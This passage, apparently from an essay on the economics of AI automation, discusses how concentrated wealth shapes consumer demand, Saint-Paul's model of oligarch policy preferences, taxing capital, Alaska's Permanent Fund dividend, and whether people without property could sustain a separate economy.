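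Zandi infers what these households spend instead of observing their purchases. He uses Federal Reserve data to estimate each group's after-tax income and how much of it the group saved, and counts the rest as spending. Any error in estimated saving therefore carries over to spending. If a household has $300,000 after tax and Zandi estimates that it saved $60,000, he counts $240,000 as spending. If it really saved $120,000, it spent only $180,000, and his estimate is a third too high. Saving is especially hard to measure for rich households, because much of the growth in their wealth comes from rising share prices rather than money they put aside.

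The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead asks households what they bought. In its Consumer Expenditure Survey, the tenth of households with the highest incomes accounts for a little under a quarter of spending. This figure is probably too low, because very rich people seldom agree to take part in surveys and the spending that households report adds up to much less than the total in the national accounts. The true share is likely between a quarter and a half.

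If the top tenth of households account for half of all household spending, a household in that group spends on average nine times as much as one in the other nine tenths. If they account for a quarter, it spends three times as much. If spending is compared to voting, the richer household has nine votes in the first case and three in the second for each vote the other household has.

The estimate also has implications for how much consumer spending depends on share prices, since most gains in wealth go to people who already have a lot. If Zandi is right, a fall in AI companies' share prices could substantially reduce consumer spending before anyone loses a job to AI.

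### Firms that need a middle class

Premise 3, that final buyers are mainly households, can hold while most households lose influence. If the top tenth of households raised its share of consumer spending from 50% to 70% and the total stayed the same, the other nine tenths would spend 40% less. Household consumption would still be 68% of GDP, and every chain of sales that ended with a household would still do so. But firms would have more reason to use AI to manage investments or plan holidays for the top tenth, and less reason to use it to make cheap family meals.

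Saint-Paul (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* that some firms would suffer if AI replaced skilled workers and the middle class shrank. In his model, people buy different things as they get richer, so the distribution of income affects which products sell. Products also cost less per unit to make when more people buy them.

Suppose it costs $9 million to design a dishwasher and set up the factory, and then $300 to make each one. With 90,000 buyers, each dishwasher costs $400. With 9,000 buyers, each costs $1,300, and many of the remaining customers will give up on buying one. Losing middle-class customers can therefore ruin the factory's owner even if AI has made the factory more efficient.

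Saint-Paul then gives political power to the owners, whom he calls oligarchs, and asks which policies they would choose. They might, for example, support a universal basic income to keep their customers. He finds that makers of luxuries prefer policies that preserve a middle class, while makers of necessities lean towards automation with little redistribution.

This makes more sense if "luxury" means anything people buy after covering the basics, such as a dishwasher or a holiday. A bakery can sell bread to people on very small incomes, but a travel company cannot sell them a week in Spain. The bakery's owner would also pay part of the tax that funded a basic income.

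In *The AI Layoff Trap*, no single firm gains by protecting its customers' income. In Saint-Paul's model, a group of firms might still lobby the government to protect that income for all of them. How reassuring this is depends on which owners have more influence, which a theoretical model can't determine. Companies that sell AI would belong to neither group of owners, because they can sell to both travel companies and bakeries.

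### Taxing the owners

*Gradual Disempowerment* warned that humanity could lose its economic power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on that paper, replies that the money has to go to somebody. If neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income comes from capital, and humans own the capital. AI could even manage their investments.

The notes also consider what would happen if AI systems earned wages. Companies could quickly run more copies, and competition between the copies might push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them. If their pay stayed higher, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people.

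This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose out, but premise 4 is about households in general. Even according to the notes, only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and economic power would become much more concentrated. The reply therefore supports the premise only if governments tax the owners.

Taxing owners and giving the money to everyone else could restore most of the lost household spending. In the earlier example with no labour income, owners receive all 100 of national income and consume 40. If the government takes half of their income and gives it to everyone else, who spend 90% of it, the others consume 45 and the owners 20. Total consumption is then 65, close to the current US figure of about 68.

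Current American taxes would raise less than this example assumes. A company pays 21% of its profit to the federal government. If it pays out the rest as a dividend, a rich shareholder owes 23.8% of the dividend, so the two taxes together take about $40 of every $100 of profit. But if the company keeps the rest, its share price rises, and the shareholder owes nothing more until she sells. If she never sells, her heirs can usually avoid tax on the gain altogether. Congress could change these rules, but the people who would pay more are the best able to lobby against it.

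### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has given its residents an income from ownership since 1982. The state puts part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it around the world, and nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year gets the same dividend, children included. The payment was a record $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, or about $13,000 and $4,000 for a family of four.

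Alaska's cash dividend does not seem to stop people from working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Spending the dividend may have created enough jobs in shops and restaurants to offset any drop in how much people wanted to work.

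Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend has an advantage over wages as a source of purchasing power, because Alaskans still get it if their jobs disappear. Everyone also gets the same amount, so it adds equally to each person's influence over what firms produce.

Alaska's dividend is politically vulnerable because the state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the payment by about half. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend like any other spending, and it has competed with schools and roads for money ever since. Alaskans have kept the dividend for more than forty years because they vote and many of them care a great deal about it.

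Replacing wages would require a far larger fund. Paying each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States $1,000 a year would cost about 1% of GDP. Paying each of them $20,000 would cost $6.8 trillion a year. To cover that by paying out 5% of its value annually, about what Alaska allows, a fund would have to hold $136 trillion. The total net worth of American households was about $180 trillion in late 2025.

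A government could hardly buy three quarters of the country's capital for a fund. But if AI tripled the value of that capital, the same fund would need only a quarter of it. A government that wanted such a fund would therefore do better to buy shares before their price reflected the gains.

### A separate economy for everyone else

Some economists think that even people with no shares and no dividend would be all right. *Dr Doom's doom-loop*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, considers a world where robots make everything. If ordinary people get to consume what the robots make, they don't need jobs. If they can't consume it, they will still need food, clothes and haircuts, so they will provide these for each other as they do now. The Institute concludes that there is no problem in either case.

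Demand for human work does not vanish just because machines can do it more cheaply. A hairdresser and a plumber who can't afford robots can still trade haircuts for plumbing repairs. If they could keep everything they use today, they would be no poorer, however rich the robots' owners became.

Households may not be able to keep trading among themselves, because they need land, electricity and materials that the machine economy also uses. A tenant farmer who grows vegetables for his neighbours can pay only as much rent as their purchases allow. If a company offers his landlord five times as much for a solar farm, the landlord will probably take it. The farmer would then have nowhere to grow food, even though he still has the skill and his neighbours still need the food.

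Something like this happened in the Scottish Highlands in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Landlords evicted thousands of families who lived mostly from their own crops and cattle, because sheep farmers would pay more for the land. Until then, the families had been trading with each other successfully. Many moved to poor plots on the coast, and others emigrated.

A mild form of this competition already exists in electricity. PJM runs the power grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, and it pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and planned data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025, bringing the total to $14.7 billion. Households pay part of that through their bills, whether or not they use AI. Higher prices should in time lead companies to build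 more power stations, which would ease the shortage, but the supply of land is harder to increase.

The separate economy would also have to buy things it could not make. A town can supply its own bread and haircuts, but not its own insulin or phones. To pay for such things, the separate economy would need to sell something to the machine economy. If machines could do everything more cheaply, it might have little to offer except land or handmade goods valued for their novelty.

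If the farmer owns his field, he can turn the solar company down or live on the rent it pays him. The Institute's argument therefore works for people who own enough land and energy to support themselves. But about a third of American households rent their homes, and most homeowners have no land that could support them.

The Institute also cites a paper by the economist William Nordhaus in which real wages eventually rise by 200% a year. In his simulation, machines never fully replace people, so each worker becomes more valuable as machines multiply. In the simulations by Korinek and Suh that Kulveit and colleagues draw on, the tasks that only people can do run out, and wages collapse. If Nordhaus is right, nobody would need a separate economy. If Korinek and Suh's case is closer to the truth, people without property could keep one going only if the law reserved land and power for them, even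 when machine owners would pay more.
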